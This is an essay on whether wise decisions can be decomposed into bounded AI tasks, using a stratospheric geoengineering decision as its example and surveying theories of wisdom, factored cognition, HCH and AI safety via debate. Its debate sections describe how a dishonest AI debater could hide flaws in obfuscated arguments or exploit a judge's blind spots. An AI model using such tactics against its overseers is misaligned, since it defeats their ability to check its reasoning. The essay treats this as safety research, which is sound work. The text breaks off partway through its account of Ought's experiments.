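# Whether wise judgment can be broken into tasks for bounded AI tools

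## The question, and what wise judgment means

Artificial intelligence systems can already do many parts of the work that goes into a large decision, such as summarizing research, estimating how likely an event is, and looking for faults in an argument. Some people propose that humanity limit the AI systems it uses for its most serious choices to such tasks, and not build more general and independent systems that might decide in its place. The proposal works only if these tasks, done well and combined, can produce a wise decision, or if people can supply whatever the tasks leave out. Philosophers have long asked what wisdom consists of, psychologists have more recently tried to measure it, and computer scientists have experimented with splitting hard questions into small ones.

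### One decision and three tools

Suppose an international commission must decide whether to authorise a long programme of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Aircraft would release fine particles, or a gas that forms them, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. The particles would reflect a small part of the incoming sunlight and cool the surface, as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did for a year or two. They would not remove carbon dioxide from the air. Because the particles fall out within a few years, the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as people wanted the cooling. If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming they had offset would return quickly. Rainfall would also change, by different amounts in different regions.

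The commission has three AI tools. It would give the summariser several thousand papers and ask for two pages on what the Pinatubo record and the climate models imply about summer rain over South Asia, with the main disagreements marked. The forecaster would get questions with dates and thresholds, such as how likely a war or a budget crisis is to ground the aircraft for more than twelve months in the first thirty years. The critic would read the draft recommendation and name the step with the least evidence.

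Even if all three do this without error, the commission still has to decide whether rain over South Asia was the right thing to ask about, rather than the ozone layer or who owns the aircraft. It has to weigh relief from heat in some countries against poorer harvests in others. It must judge whether people alive now may commit their grandchildren to a programme that is dangerous to stop, whose consent it needs, and how much to trust a probability for something that has never happened. It may need to see that "authorise or refuse" is a bad pair of options, and that a short trial with a fixed end would be better. At some point, somebody must also stop asking questions and combine the answers into one judgment, a step called recombination.

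Each of the three systems is a bounded tool, meaning an AI system that does one specified task on the material it receives, then stops, and pursues no goals of its own between tasks. A bounded tool can be very capable, but the same underlying model stops being one as soon as somebody sets it running with a standing goal. "Tell us whether to authorise the programme" is also a single request with an end, and if it counted as a specified task, any judgment could trivially be broken into tasks because the whole judgment would be one task. So a task counts as specified only when the person who writes the request can say what a finished and acceptable answer would look like without having already made the larger judgment.

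### Why the question arises

Much of the interest in decisions on this scale comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They have argued that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to a low level, it should spend a long time working out what is worth wanting, rather than hurry to remake the world according to its present values. They call this period the long reflection. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects proposed lengths for it, including centuries or more from Ord and perhaps a million years from MacAskill in a 2018 interview. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, a society that is on course for a near-best future even though it does not yet know what that future is. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes collective deliberation in which better arguments win out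 over time.

The idea of a long reflection doesn't require people to use only tools while they reflect. That condition comes from a different line of thought. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, proposes that humanity hold off, at least for a while, from building AI that could replace it, and build AI that remains a human tool. Together, the two ideas describe a period in which people settle their long-term choices with only tools to help them. Whether that would go well depends a good deal on whether tools, and the people who use them, can produce wise judgments.

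Critics doubt that a quiet period could come first. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker (2020) asked whether humanity could reach such a state, sustain it, or use it to discover the best future. EA Forum attributes a sharper objection to Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson: removing nearly all risk of catastrophe would require large, irreversible decisions, such as those on global governance or space settlement, that the reflection was supposed to inform. The particle programme has the same timing problem. Warming would continue through a few centuries of reflection, so the commission would have to judge with whatever help it had when the question arose.

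### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller questions and combining their answers to answer the whole. The research group Ought gave the name factored cognition to a strict, recursive form in which a worker can do each piece without knowing the wider task. People who hope to handle hard judgments with bounded tools may be relying on any of three claims about decomposition. The existence claim is that there is some way to split a wise judgment into bounded tasks. The practicability claim is that people can find such a decomposition and run it at a tolerable cost and error rate. The completeness claim is that bounded tasks can cover the whole judgment, including choosing the questions, weighing the values and combining the answers.

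A decomposition can exist and still be useless, as in chess. The question of whether White can force a win from the opening position splits into the same question about every position one move later, and so on down to finished games, where the answer is plain. Each step is trivial, but there are too many steps for any computer to work through. A wise decision about the particle programme might likewise break up into millions of small questions that nobody could list in time. Errors would also accumulate. If a decomposition has a thousand steps and each is right 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes and nobody checking, then all thousand are right in only about 37 per cent of runs (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

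The practicability claim can be true while the completeness claim is false. Suppose the commission's staff, who have worked on the problem for years, write forty good questions, send them to the tools and have usable answers within a month. The commissioners weigh the answers and vote. People have found a decomposition and run it with little effort. But the staff chose the questions and the commissioners did the weighing, and perhaps none of them could write down what they did as a task for a tool.

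Supporters of tools as an aid to human decision-makers therefore need the practicability claim but not the completeness claim, because people supply the rest. The completeness claim matters to anyone who wants the tools to produce the whole judgment, or who suspects that the people involved would do little more than approve the result. If it is false, that alone does not show that humanity needs a more general AI, because the commissioners already have general understanding, though it may be slow, patchy and spread across many people.

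### What philosophers and psychologists mean by wisdom

Testing the three claims requires some idea of what makes a judgment wise. Aristotle's account in the *Nicomachean Ethics* still shapes the discussion. He described practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, as a settled capacity to deliberate well about what is good for human beings and to act accordingly. He distinguished it from scientific knowledge, which concerns what could not be otherwise; from craft, which aims at a product; and from cleverness, which finds the means to any end, good or bad. He also thought it required experience, because action concerns particular cases, and he observed that young people can excel at geometry and still lack practical wisdom. A tool that finds the means to whatever end people give it is clever in Aristotle's sense, so something other than that cleverness has to ensure that the end is good.

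Psychologists have since tried to break wisdom into measurable parts. In the 2026 opinion article *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, build on that work to ask what a wise machine would be like. Their 2024 preprint of the same title has a table of seven theories of wisdom, four of which matter most for this question.

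Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory defines wisdom as using knowledge and skill for the common good. Guided by positive ethical values, the wise person balances their own interests with those of other people and society, and the short term with the long term, and then adapts to their surroundings, changes them or chooses new ones. In the Berlin wisdom model, which Paul Baltes and Jacqui Smith set out in a 2008 article, wisdom is expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. It includes knowing facts about human nature and strategies for dealing with life's problems, and being aware that context, values and circumstances vary. Igor Grossmann's wise reasoning model describes how people think rather than what they know: they recognise the limits of their knowledge, seek out and integrate other people's viewpoints, and expect change. Grossmann and other researchers proposed the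 common wisdom model to capture what these theories share. It has a moral part (balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing truth, aiming at the common good) and a metacognitive part, which concerns thinking about one's own thinking (attending to context, taking several perspectives, considering near and distant effects, reflecting, knowing one's limits).

The choice among these theories affects what a tool could supply. If wisdom is mostly expertise, as in the Berlin model, then much of it is information, which a summariser can supply. If it is a manner of reasoning, a user can request it ("list what this draft takes for granted"), though a tool asked for humility may not show it. The moral half is harder to supply. The commission can ask a tool what would serve the common good under some definition, but wanting the common good is an aim, and bounded tools by definition have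 no aims of their own. Three of the seven theories compared in the preprint also include the regulation of emotion or compassion for others, which nobody would expect to get from a query.

Johnson and colleagues agree that concern for others is central in most theories. They suggest that caring about the common good may often be the most effective policy even for a selfish person, because people meet the same partners again and have reputations to protect. That explanation barely applies to the particle programme, where most of the people affected are not yet born and cannot return a favour or damage a reputation.

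They also hold that most people are sometimes wise and sometimes foolish, and so reject the idea that only a few sages are wise. It is therefore reasonable to ask about wise judgments one at a time, and to ask whether a procedure could produce one even if no single participant were especially wise.

### Wisdom as the management of strategies

Johnson and colleagues begin their account of wisdom by asking what it is for. A textbook problem has a right answer and comes with the information needed to find it. Many real problems are what Johnson and colleagues call intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimisation do not apply. The article lists seven ways a problem can be intractable, and the particle programme exhibits all of them.

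Two features of a choice concern goals. A choice is *incommensurable* when it involves values that can't be measured on a common scale, such as lives saved from heat and a people's claim to the rains their farming depends on. It is *transformative* when the outcome changes what people want. Children who grow up with solar geoengineering may come to think it normal, so the decision to use it would change the preferences by which later generations judge it.

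Another four concern probabilities. The programme is *radically uncertain* because nobody can list all the ways governments might react to it. It is *chaotic* because tiny differences in starting conditions decide the weather over one region in one season. It is *nonstationary* because emissions, economies and alliances will keep changing, so a pattern that held in the first decade may fail in the fifth. And it is *out of distribution*, meaning far outside anybody's experience, because volcanoes offer only brief comparisons and no one has kept the cooling going for a century.

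The seventh is computational. Finding the best schedule of flights by latitude, altitude and season for a hundred years, allowing for every government's response to every change, is *computationally explosive*, meaning that an optimal answer exists in principle but no feasible amount of computing would find it.

On this account, people use object-level strategies to cope with such problems. These strategies produce candidate answers to the problem itself. Some are heuristics, rules of thumb that use a few pieces of information instead of a full analysis. An example for the commission would be "Do not start what you cannot safely stop." Heuristics can do better than elaborate calculation when data are scarce, because a complicated method fits chance patterns in the data. Another strategy is narrative thinking, in which a person builds a causal story from knowledge and analogies to explain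 or predict, for instance by tracing how a banking crisis might lead one country, then three, to stop paying for the aircraft. Formal procedures, such as a cost-benefit calculation or a risk score, are a third kind.

A good stock of such strategies still falls short of wisdom, because somebody has to manage them. Johnson and colleagues divide that management into three processes, each a response to a way in which strategies fail:

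- Strategies need information. The cost-benefit calculation requires a figure for harvest losses in countries that keep poor records, and somebody has to notice that the figure is missing and go and find it. This is input-seeking.
- Strategies give conflicting advice, as proverbs do. The rule against starting what one cannot stop points to refusal, while a rule against letting avoidable harm continue points to authorisation. Conflict resolution is the process that selects the strategy that suits the case.
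- Strategies break when conditions are unfavourable. The calculation might favour a version of the programme that ruins one small country for a slight gain elsewhere, and somebody has to see that the result is absurd. The article calls this outcome-monitoring, or sanity checking.

Those processes rely on six metacognitive strategies, and an invented character in the article uses four of them in turn. Daphne, a leading cardiologist, realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms (intellectual humility). She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking), considers whether something unusual about this patient limits the value of the colleague's knowledge (context adaptability), and adopts the colleague's view (epistemic deference). The other two strategies are scenario flexibility, which means considering the different ways events might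 unfold, and viewpoint balancing, which means recognising and integrating conflicting interests.

This opinion article reports no new experiment. It argues for the two-level picture on the grounds that the picture fits a handful of invented cases and captures what earlier theories have in common. It also claims that metacognition is the weak point of current AI, based on findings that language models invent answers when they should admit ignorance and misjudge the strength of their evidence. The studies the preprint cites for this date from 2024, and models have changed a great deal since. The account of human wisdom does not depend on the claim about AI.

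This picture supports arguments both for and against decomposition. It seems to allow a division of labour, with tools proposing answers at the lower level and somebody choosing among them at the upper level. Johnson and colleagues sketch ways to build the upper level from separate parts, including modules that audit another module's output and independent AI systems that must debate an answer before it becomes final, though they describe these ideas as speculative. But the upper-level processes all require a view of several strategies at once and of how well each suits the case. Johnson and colleagues note in the preprint that people already hand much of their thinking to colleagues and institutions, and that it is unclear how such distributed thinking compares, in AI, with one extensive and integrated store of knowledge.

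### Intelligence, expertise and accurate forecasts

The same framework helps to separate wisdom from three things that resemble it, including intelligence. Solving a tricky integral takes intelligence, but few people would call it wise, because the problem has a right answer and the solver knows what would count as finding it. Samuel Johnson, the article's first author, says in the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* that if the cleverest person alive were a toddler, nobody would give that child control of nuclear weapons.

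Expertise is closer to wisdom, and the Berlin model treats wisdom as a kind of expertise. But Daphne's expertise is in hearts, and she seems wise in her story because she recognized the limits of that expertise. An atmospheric chemist on the commission could judge better than anyone else how particles behave and still have no special standing on whether one generation may bind the next.

Forecasting accuracy is the easiest of the three to check, because we can eventually compare forecasts with what happened. It is also the most likely to be mistaken for wisdom in a machine, but wise judgment requires more. A forecaster answers a question that somebody else chose. Two commissioners can accept every probability from the same forecaster and still vote differently, because one of them cares more about the worst case or about people living a century from now. And a commission with poor forecasts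 can decide well if it knows that they are poor and picks an option it can reverse. Ron, another of the article's characters, is a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what might have caused it. The exercise is useful to him even if he doesn't estimate the probability of defeat.

### Wisdom as the stored results of past search

AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarises the argument of Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize. Laine distinguishes direct optimisation, in which a thinker solves a problem by searching through alternatives on the spot, from amortised optimisation, in which the thinker draws on data and computation from the past. A cook uses direct optimisation when she works out from chemistry how long to boil a poisonous root, and amortised optimisation when she follows her grandmother's method,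 which came from generations of trial and error. Laine thinks much of wisdom consists of mental qualities that owe more to amortised optimisation than to direct optimisation.

If that is right, bounded tools have better prospects than the two-level account suggests. Laine classes large language models as products of amortised optimisation, since training distils an enormous record of past human effort. A request to such a model would then draw on stored wisdom. He argues that stored results are most useful when the world changes slowly, and that AI is likely to speed change up, though he offers a model in which they never become entirely irrelevant. He thinks AI could help people avoid some large strategic errors, for example by simulating novel situations, but doubts that it can easily rescue them from a wrong paradigm. Stored results would be of little use to the particle programme, because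 there is no past programme to draw on.

David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, objected that a practice is not wise just because it emerged from a long process of selection. Some people who follow an inherited method know that many generations refined it and that they are unlikely to improve on it, while others copy it out of superstition. Both groups use the stored result, but only the first is being wise, so the difference must lie in open, deliberate reasoning about when to trust it. Selection also favours things that benefit nobody, such as jokes and rumours that are simply good at spreading. Manley adds that if wisdom is partly marked by being hard to explain, as Laine holds, builders should be wary of making AI systems whose deep-sounding advice people accept without seeing any reasoning. He was commenting on the original submission, which made a bolder claim than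 the published essays do. Another judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, was persuaded that Laine's distinction explains much of the contrast between intelligence and wisdom.

Manley's objection seems right, but it leaves much of Laine's account intact. Johnson and colleagues say that much folk wisdom consists of heuristics that cultures evolved and handed down, so Laine's account describes well where many object-level strategies come from. It does less to explain how a person knows which of them to use today. Thane Ruthenis, who took second prize in the same competition, located wisdom in that ability, which he described as higher-order rules that work on the rules people use for planning. Manley thought this the finer analysis, but warned that it captures one characteristic thing wise people do, not the whole of wisdom.

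As a working definition, a wise judgment is a decision on an intractable problem in which the people deciding choose strategies that suit the case, know how far to trust those strategies, notice when the results make no sense, and give due weight to the interests of everyone affected.

### Which parts a commission could hand over

The table shows whether each component of wisdom from these accounts could be a specified task, meaning that a commissioner could write the request and describe an acceptable answer before making the larger judgment. "Doubtful" means there is no obvious way to write such a request, though one may exist.

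| Component of wisdom | What the commission might ask | Can it be a bounded request? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Summarise what eruptions and models show about rainfall | Yes |
| Stock of strategies | List the rules that earlier bodies used for projects that were hard to reverse | Yes |
| Scenario flexibility | Describe ten ways in which the programme could end early | Yes, though no list of outcomes is complete |
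| Perspective seeking | State the best case that rain-fed farmers could make against the programme | Yes for a named group; choosing which groups to name is doubtful |
| Intellectual humility | Mark the claims in this draft that rest on weak evidence | In part: it covers gaps in the draft, and misses questions that nobody asked |
| Epistemic deference | Compare the past accuracy of two expert panels on ozone | In part: a track record is checkable, but the panels may have none on a new problem |
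| Context adaptability | List how the programme resembles and differs from the Pinatubo eruption | In part: listing differences is easy, and saying which of them matter is doubtful |
| Outcome-monitoring | Raise an alert if rainfall drops below a set level | In part: yes for thresholds set beforehand, doubtful for absurd results that nobody foresaw |
| Input-seeking | Say what else the commission needs to know | Doubtful: a good answer seems to need the whole problem in view |
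| Conflict resolution | Say whether caution or urgency should govern this case | Doubtful: the answer is close to being the judgment itself |
| Viewpoint balancing | Weigh cooler cities against poorer harvests, and the living against the unborn | Doubtful unless somebody supplies the weights |
| Concern for the common good | None: this is an aim that the commission brings to its requests | Doubtful |

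## What it means for a judgment to decompose

Splitting a problem helps most when its parts have little effect on one another. Herbert Simon gave the classic account of such cases in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the elements within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, while the whole building takes days. During those days, an observer needs only one thermometer in each room to learn everything about that room that matters for the rest of the building.

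In what Simon called a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period, it depends on them only in aggregate. For example, a room responds to the average temperature of the next room, not to the temperature of each cubicle in it. Simon pointed out that very few of the systems one could write down have this property, although many in nature do.

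Some parts of the decision on the particle programme seem largely separable from the rest. Chemists can work out how fast the particles fall and how strongly they cool the surface, and the rest of the inquiry needs only a few numbers from them. Other parts depend on each other. How long the programme should run depends on who has agreed to it. Governments will agree or refuse according to what happens to their rain, the rain depends on the flight schedule, and the schedule depends on how long the programme should run. Anyone who settles one of these questions alone has to guess the answers to the others. Simon found a similar exception in the economy, where most industries deal mainly with a few others but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. Whose interests count, and how much, may have the same place in a large decision, because almost every other answer changes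 with it.

Simon also showed how much work people can save by checking parts separately. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, he needs about five hundred, because he can tell that one dial is right before he sets the others. People can eventually find out whether something will ground the aircraft for a year by waiting, but waiting will never show them how much weight the unborn should have.

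Simon did not think every whole could be treated this way. He held that a person can believe a system is nothing more than its interacting parts and still be unable, in practice, to work out how the whole behaves from them. He also left open whether the world really is hierarchical or only looks that way because people fail to notice and understand the parts that are not. *Simon on complexity* (2013) judges his picture of social systems significantly incomplete because he never took up the later theory of complex adaptive systems.

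### Copies that consult copies

Factored cognition applies decomposition to thinking. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You could answer some questions in fifteen minutes with a computer. You could answer many more if, during those minutes, you could hand up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Ought asks which tasks would still be out of reach if each copy had a hundred copies of its own, and so on.

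Andreas Stuhlmüller, who presented the project in talks in 2018, described the rules in more detail. Each worker gets one question and a private workspace, and can write notes, ask subquestions or reply. Nothing passes between workspaces except questions, answers and references to longer documents. The short time limit is deliberate, since it stops any worker from building up an understanding that nobody else can inspect. Here is a small tree for the commission:

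- Should the commission authorise the programme for fifty years?
  - What would happen if the flights stopped in year twenty?
    - How quickly would the warming they had offset return?
    - How likely is a halt of more than twelve months by then?
  - How much food would farmers in eastern India lose?
    - By what percentage would summer rain there change?
    - How much rice does a field lose when summer rain falls by 5 per cent?
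  - Whose consent does the commission need?

Each worker combines the replies from below into an answer for the worker above. The question about rice is a self-contained subtask because the person answering it doesn't need to know anything about aircraft. But the worker at the top chose which three questions to ask, and if they didn't think of a short trial with a fixed end, nobody below can suggest one.

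Workers may also ask for help with the splitting, for instance "What is a good way to approach this question?" Choosing the questions then becomes one more task to delegate, as the completeness claim requires. But good questions often come out of the answers to earlier ones. Somebody may think of the short trial only after learning that the particles fall out within a few years. A person who works on a problem for a decade can go back and forth between asking and answering thousands of times, while a worker with fifteen minutes can do it only a few times.

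In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Paul Christiano took the recursion to its limit. He imagined a man called Hugh who can consult a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who is consulting another copy, without end. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as the most precise available definition of a person's enlightened judgment. He was unsure how capable a buildable version would be. A commenter objected that the definition may not fix a single answer. For example, if Hugh simply repeats whatever the machine tells him, any answer satisfies the definition. A tree with a bottom level, where the last copies must answer without help, avoids this problem.

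With a hundred assistants for each worker and three levels of assistants, such a tree has 1,010,101 workers, and their quarter-hours add up to about 29 years of continuous labour. Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for getting the result of the tree without running it. As Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) summarise it in *AI safety via debate*, a person splits a question into subquestions, the current AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly. In the next round the person has a better assistant, so the combined answers improve. After several rounds the system should roughly match a deep tree.

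Christiano meant this as a way to train powerful AI that stays within human-approved reasoning, and it is only loosely related to bounded tools. The trained system may still answer one question and stop, but it learns to reproduce the tree's answers, not necessarily the small steps that people could have checked.

### Why a decomposition is easy to find and hard to use

The definition of a bounded tool rules out treating the whole judgment as a single task, but not the opposite trick of cutting it into pieces so small that each one is trivial.

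Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes how a member of the team used question-answering to build an evaluator for the lambda calculus, a tiny notation in which people can write any computer program. Workers answered the question "What does this expression evaluate to?" for two short examples. By then the software had recorded every kind of step it would need, and it could evaluate all later expressions by itself, including ones that compute powers of numbers and ones that never finish. Question-and-answer workspaces can therefore run any program. Stuhlmüller rightly concluded that if factored cognition fails at some problem, it will be because the workers could not come up with the program through short tasks, not because the framework could not run it.

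By the same reasoning, the claim that a decomposition exists is almost trivial. If any computer could reach a wise decision on the particle programme, the decision splits into the additions and multiplications the computer performs, and a clerk could do each of them on paper. But a clerk who multiplies two numbers learns nothing about rain or consent, since the same multiplication could be part of a wise decision, a foolish one or a weather forecast. Clerks could check every step, find no mistake, and still not know whether the conclusion is sensible, because they would have checked only that each step followed the instructions, and not whether the instructions were good.

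For the claim to matter, the pieces must be large enough to mean something to whoever does or checks them. Someone must also be able to see why correct answers to the pieces would make a correct answer to the whole. The rice question meets both conditions, because a farmer can judge the answer and anyone can see how it bears on food supply. Finally, finding the split must take less wisdom than making the judgment itself. If a procedure works only after someone wise has designed it for the case at hand, it records that person's judgment. It can still be valuable, since others can inspect and reuse it, but it has not replaced the wise person.

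### Letting an opponent choose the step

Irving and colleagues proposed a way for someone who sees only one small step of an argument to learn about the whole. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins and the other loses. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

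Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice says 170. The judge cannot count them all, so he asks her to split the total. She claims 95 below 500, which is true, and 75 above, which is false. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half. Alice must split her 75 in the same way, and Bob again points to the half that contains the error. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore reject Alice's total by adding small numbers and making one check.

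The general result is stated in terms of computational complexity. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual stand-in for "practical". A judge with that much time who works alone can answer the questions in the class P. If a single AI system proposes an answer with evidence and the judge only checks it, the judge can answer questions in NP. Each further turn of argument and reply extends the range of questions, and when the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the range becomes PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

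Irving and colleagues' theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the correct answer. The proof is short. By a known result, every such problem is equivalent to a statement of the form "there is a move for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, there is a move for Alice such that...", ending in a quick check, and that statement describes a debate that Alice can win. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy for human judges. Its assumptions hold unevenly outside mathematics:

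- The debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. This fails for every real question, moral or otherwise. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, but the debaters must then write out the full argument in a form that a human could judge.
- The judge makes no mistakes, and the designer may choose the judge to suit the problem. On moral questions the judges are whoever the commission has. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and doubt that people will easily give up mistaken moral feelings.
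- The last step has a correct answer that the judge can check. A number is prime or it is not. Whether one country's harvests outweigh another's relief from heat comes with no such test, and people cannot fully state the criteria by which they decide it.
- One line of argument is enough. This works when considerations combine by something as simple as addition, because a debater can attack one entry in the sum. Irving and colleagues were not sure that it works in general, and weighing unlike goods is the obvious hard case.
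- Whatever the debaters reveal is true. Two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Many strategic questions turn on what a government secretly intends or will do in thirty years, and neither side can put that on the table.
- Chance plays no part. If a simulation has random steps, a dishonest debater can pick the luck at each one so that every step looks plausible and the final outcome is wildly improbable. A strategist's story about how a trade dispute leads to a war over the aircraft can mislead in exactly this way.

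The two sides should also be about equally strong, a condition designers can meet by having the same system play both. Irving and colleagues also suggest telling judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that nobody can settle the question. That helps when values share no common scale, because a debater could then win by arguing that they cannot be ranked. The commission would still have to make the decision.

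### Arguments that hide their own flaw

The assumption of unlimited computing power soon proved important. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified a problem they called obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how the debater on the wrong side built long, complicated chains of argument to which the debater on the right side could find no short, simple reply.

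Factoring shows how this can happen. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal either factor. Alice supports her claim with two smaller ones, that no divisor lies in the lower half of the candidates and that none lies in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on ordinary computers. So he guesses. If he guesses wrong even once in about a thousand halvings, the remaining candidates include no factor, so everything Alice claims from then on is true and she wins. The game works like the one about counting primes, except that Bob cannot do the search that the theorem assumed he could.

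Here Bob could answer with the fast test, if the judge would accept it. The worry is about questions for which there is no other method. For example, every expert on the commission could be convinced that something is wrong with a four-hundred-page case that the particle programme is safe, but be unable to say where.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that a hidden flaw counts against the person who hid it. Alice, now the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice cannot find a clear mistake in Bob's numbers either, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen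 and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort.

An honest prover can lose under this protocol, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the conclusion. An argument that needs a hundred separate claims to be true is unstable, because slight doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument in which many considerations support the same conclusion, and several could fail without harm, may be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it right to be suspicious of conclusions that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments. That seems sound for the particle programme, but some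 true conclusions may have only fragile arguments, and the protocol would reject them. A 2026 revision corrected the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

Both versions of debate assume that the judge answers the final small question correctly, so neither helps when that question is itself a disputed matter of value.

### The arithmetic of error

Real judges make mistakes, and small error rates compound, as they did in the decomposition with a thousand steps. If a judge gets each of n necessary steps wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability of getting them all right is (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.05, that is 0.81 for four steps and 0.006 for a hundred.

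Voting can prevent many of these failures. If three people judge each step and the majority decides, the step goes wrong only when at least two of them err, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. For e = 0.05 that is 0.00725, and the probability of getting all hundred steps of a chain right rises to 0.48. Engineers have since used voting in the same way in long chains of language-model calls.

| How each step is judged (each judge errs 5 per cent of the time) | 4 steps | 100 steps |
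|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.81 | 0.006 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Majority of five, independent errors | 0.995 | 0.89 |
| Majority of three, half of each judge's errors shared | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Any number of judges, half of each judge's errors shared | at most 0.90 | at most 0.08 |
| Any number of judges, all errors shared | 0.81 | 0.006 |

The lower rows show why the judges need to be independent. People make the same mistakes when a question is misleading, when they learned from the same textbook or when they share a prejudice. If two and a half per cent of the steps would fool everybody, adding more votes will not catch those steps, and a chain of a hundred will very likely contain at least one. HCH is the extreme case, since its workers are all copies of one man, Hugh. Voting among them would remove the slips he makes when he is tired but would not correct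 his mistaken beliefs. Three runs of one language model have much the same problem. Judges also seem likely to share many of their errors on moral questions, since whole societies have agreed on things that later generations found appalling.

Although the judge in a debate rules on only one step, the formula still applies if an opponent can choose that step to exploit the judge's errors. When Alice defends a true conclusion through a hundred steps, a dishonest Bob who knows the judge's blind spots will challenge the step the judge is most likely to get wrong. Her argument is safe from him only if the judge would have ruled correctly on all hundred steps, and the probability of that is again (1 − e)^n.

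Simon's essay contains the same formula and a remedy. Two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and each has a one per cent chance of being interrupted while adding any part. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down, so he completes fewer than fifty in a million attempts. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and so on, so he loses only a few parts' work when interrupted. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. He applied the parable to problem-solving, comparing a stable unit to a partial result that people can recognise as progress. A commission can recognise progress on its rainfall estimates by checking them against the Pinatubo record before it builds on them. It has much less evidence to check whether it has weighed two regions fairly before moving to the next step.

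### What short messages leave out

A tree of workers can lose information even if no worker makes a mistake, because the workers communicate only through questions and answers. Suppose one government has promised to pay for a third of the flights for fifty years, and the commission wants to know whether to believe it. The evidence is ten thousand letters, minutes and budget lines from that government's earlier projects. Ten thousand workers read one document each and report, in two sentences, anything that bears on the government's reliability. Every document is ordinary, so nearly every worker reports nothing unusual. A historian who spent a year with the whole archive might notice that officials' promises became vaguer about a year before each project that the government abandoned. No worker could see this pattern, because it lies in small differences between documents and each worker read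 only one.

Once somebody suspects the pattern, the workers are useful again. Each can answer a self-contained question such as "How many of the promises in this letter name a date?", and the replies are easy to add up. Workers could also propose hundreds of possible patterns and test them all. This would succeed if the right one was on the list, but each guess could take up to ten thousand readings. Longer messages would only shift the reading to whoever receives them, who could end up with ten thousand full documents.

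This limit constrains factored cognition more than bounded tools in general. A bounded tool may read the entire archive in response to one request, because the definition restricts its goals and its stopping point but not how much it reads. The commission could ask such a tool which signs preceded the projects that the government dropped, and no historian would need to suspect the answer beforehand. But the commission would still have to think of looking at the abandoned projects.

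## Ought's experiments with people working on small pieces

In theory, people with fifteen minutes and one narrow question each can contribute to almost any problem. Ought ran several rounds of experiments between 2018 and 2020 to see how people would manage in practice. By July 2018 it had released Mosaic, a prototype web app for splitting questions into trees of subquestions (Ought, 2018). The most debated experiment used a simpler arrangement, in which players, often strangers to each other, took turns at the same piece of work.

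### A programming relay

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested a game in which a team solves a programming puzzle by email. Each player has ten minutes and then must send the next player whatever they will need. Ben Goldhaber turned the idea into a web app called Relay and ran it for Ought from September to November 2018. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The first player saw only the puzzle, and each later player also saw what earlier players had left.

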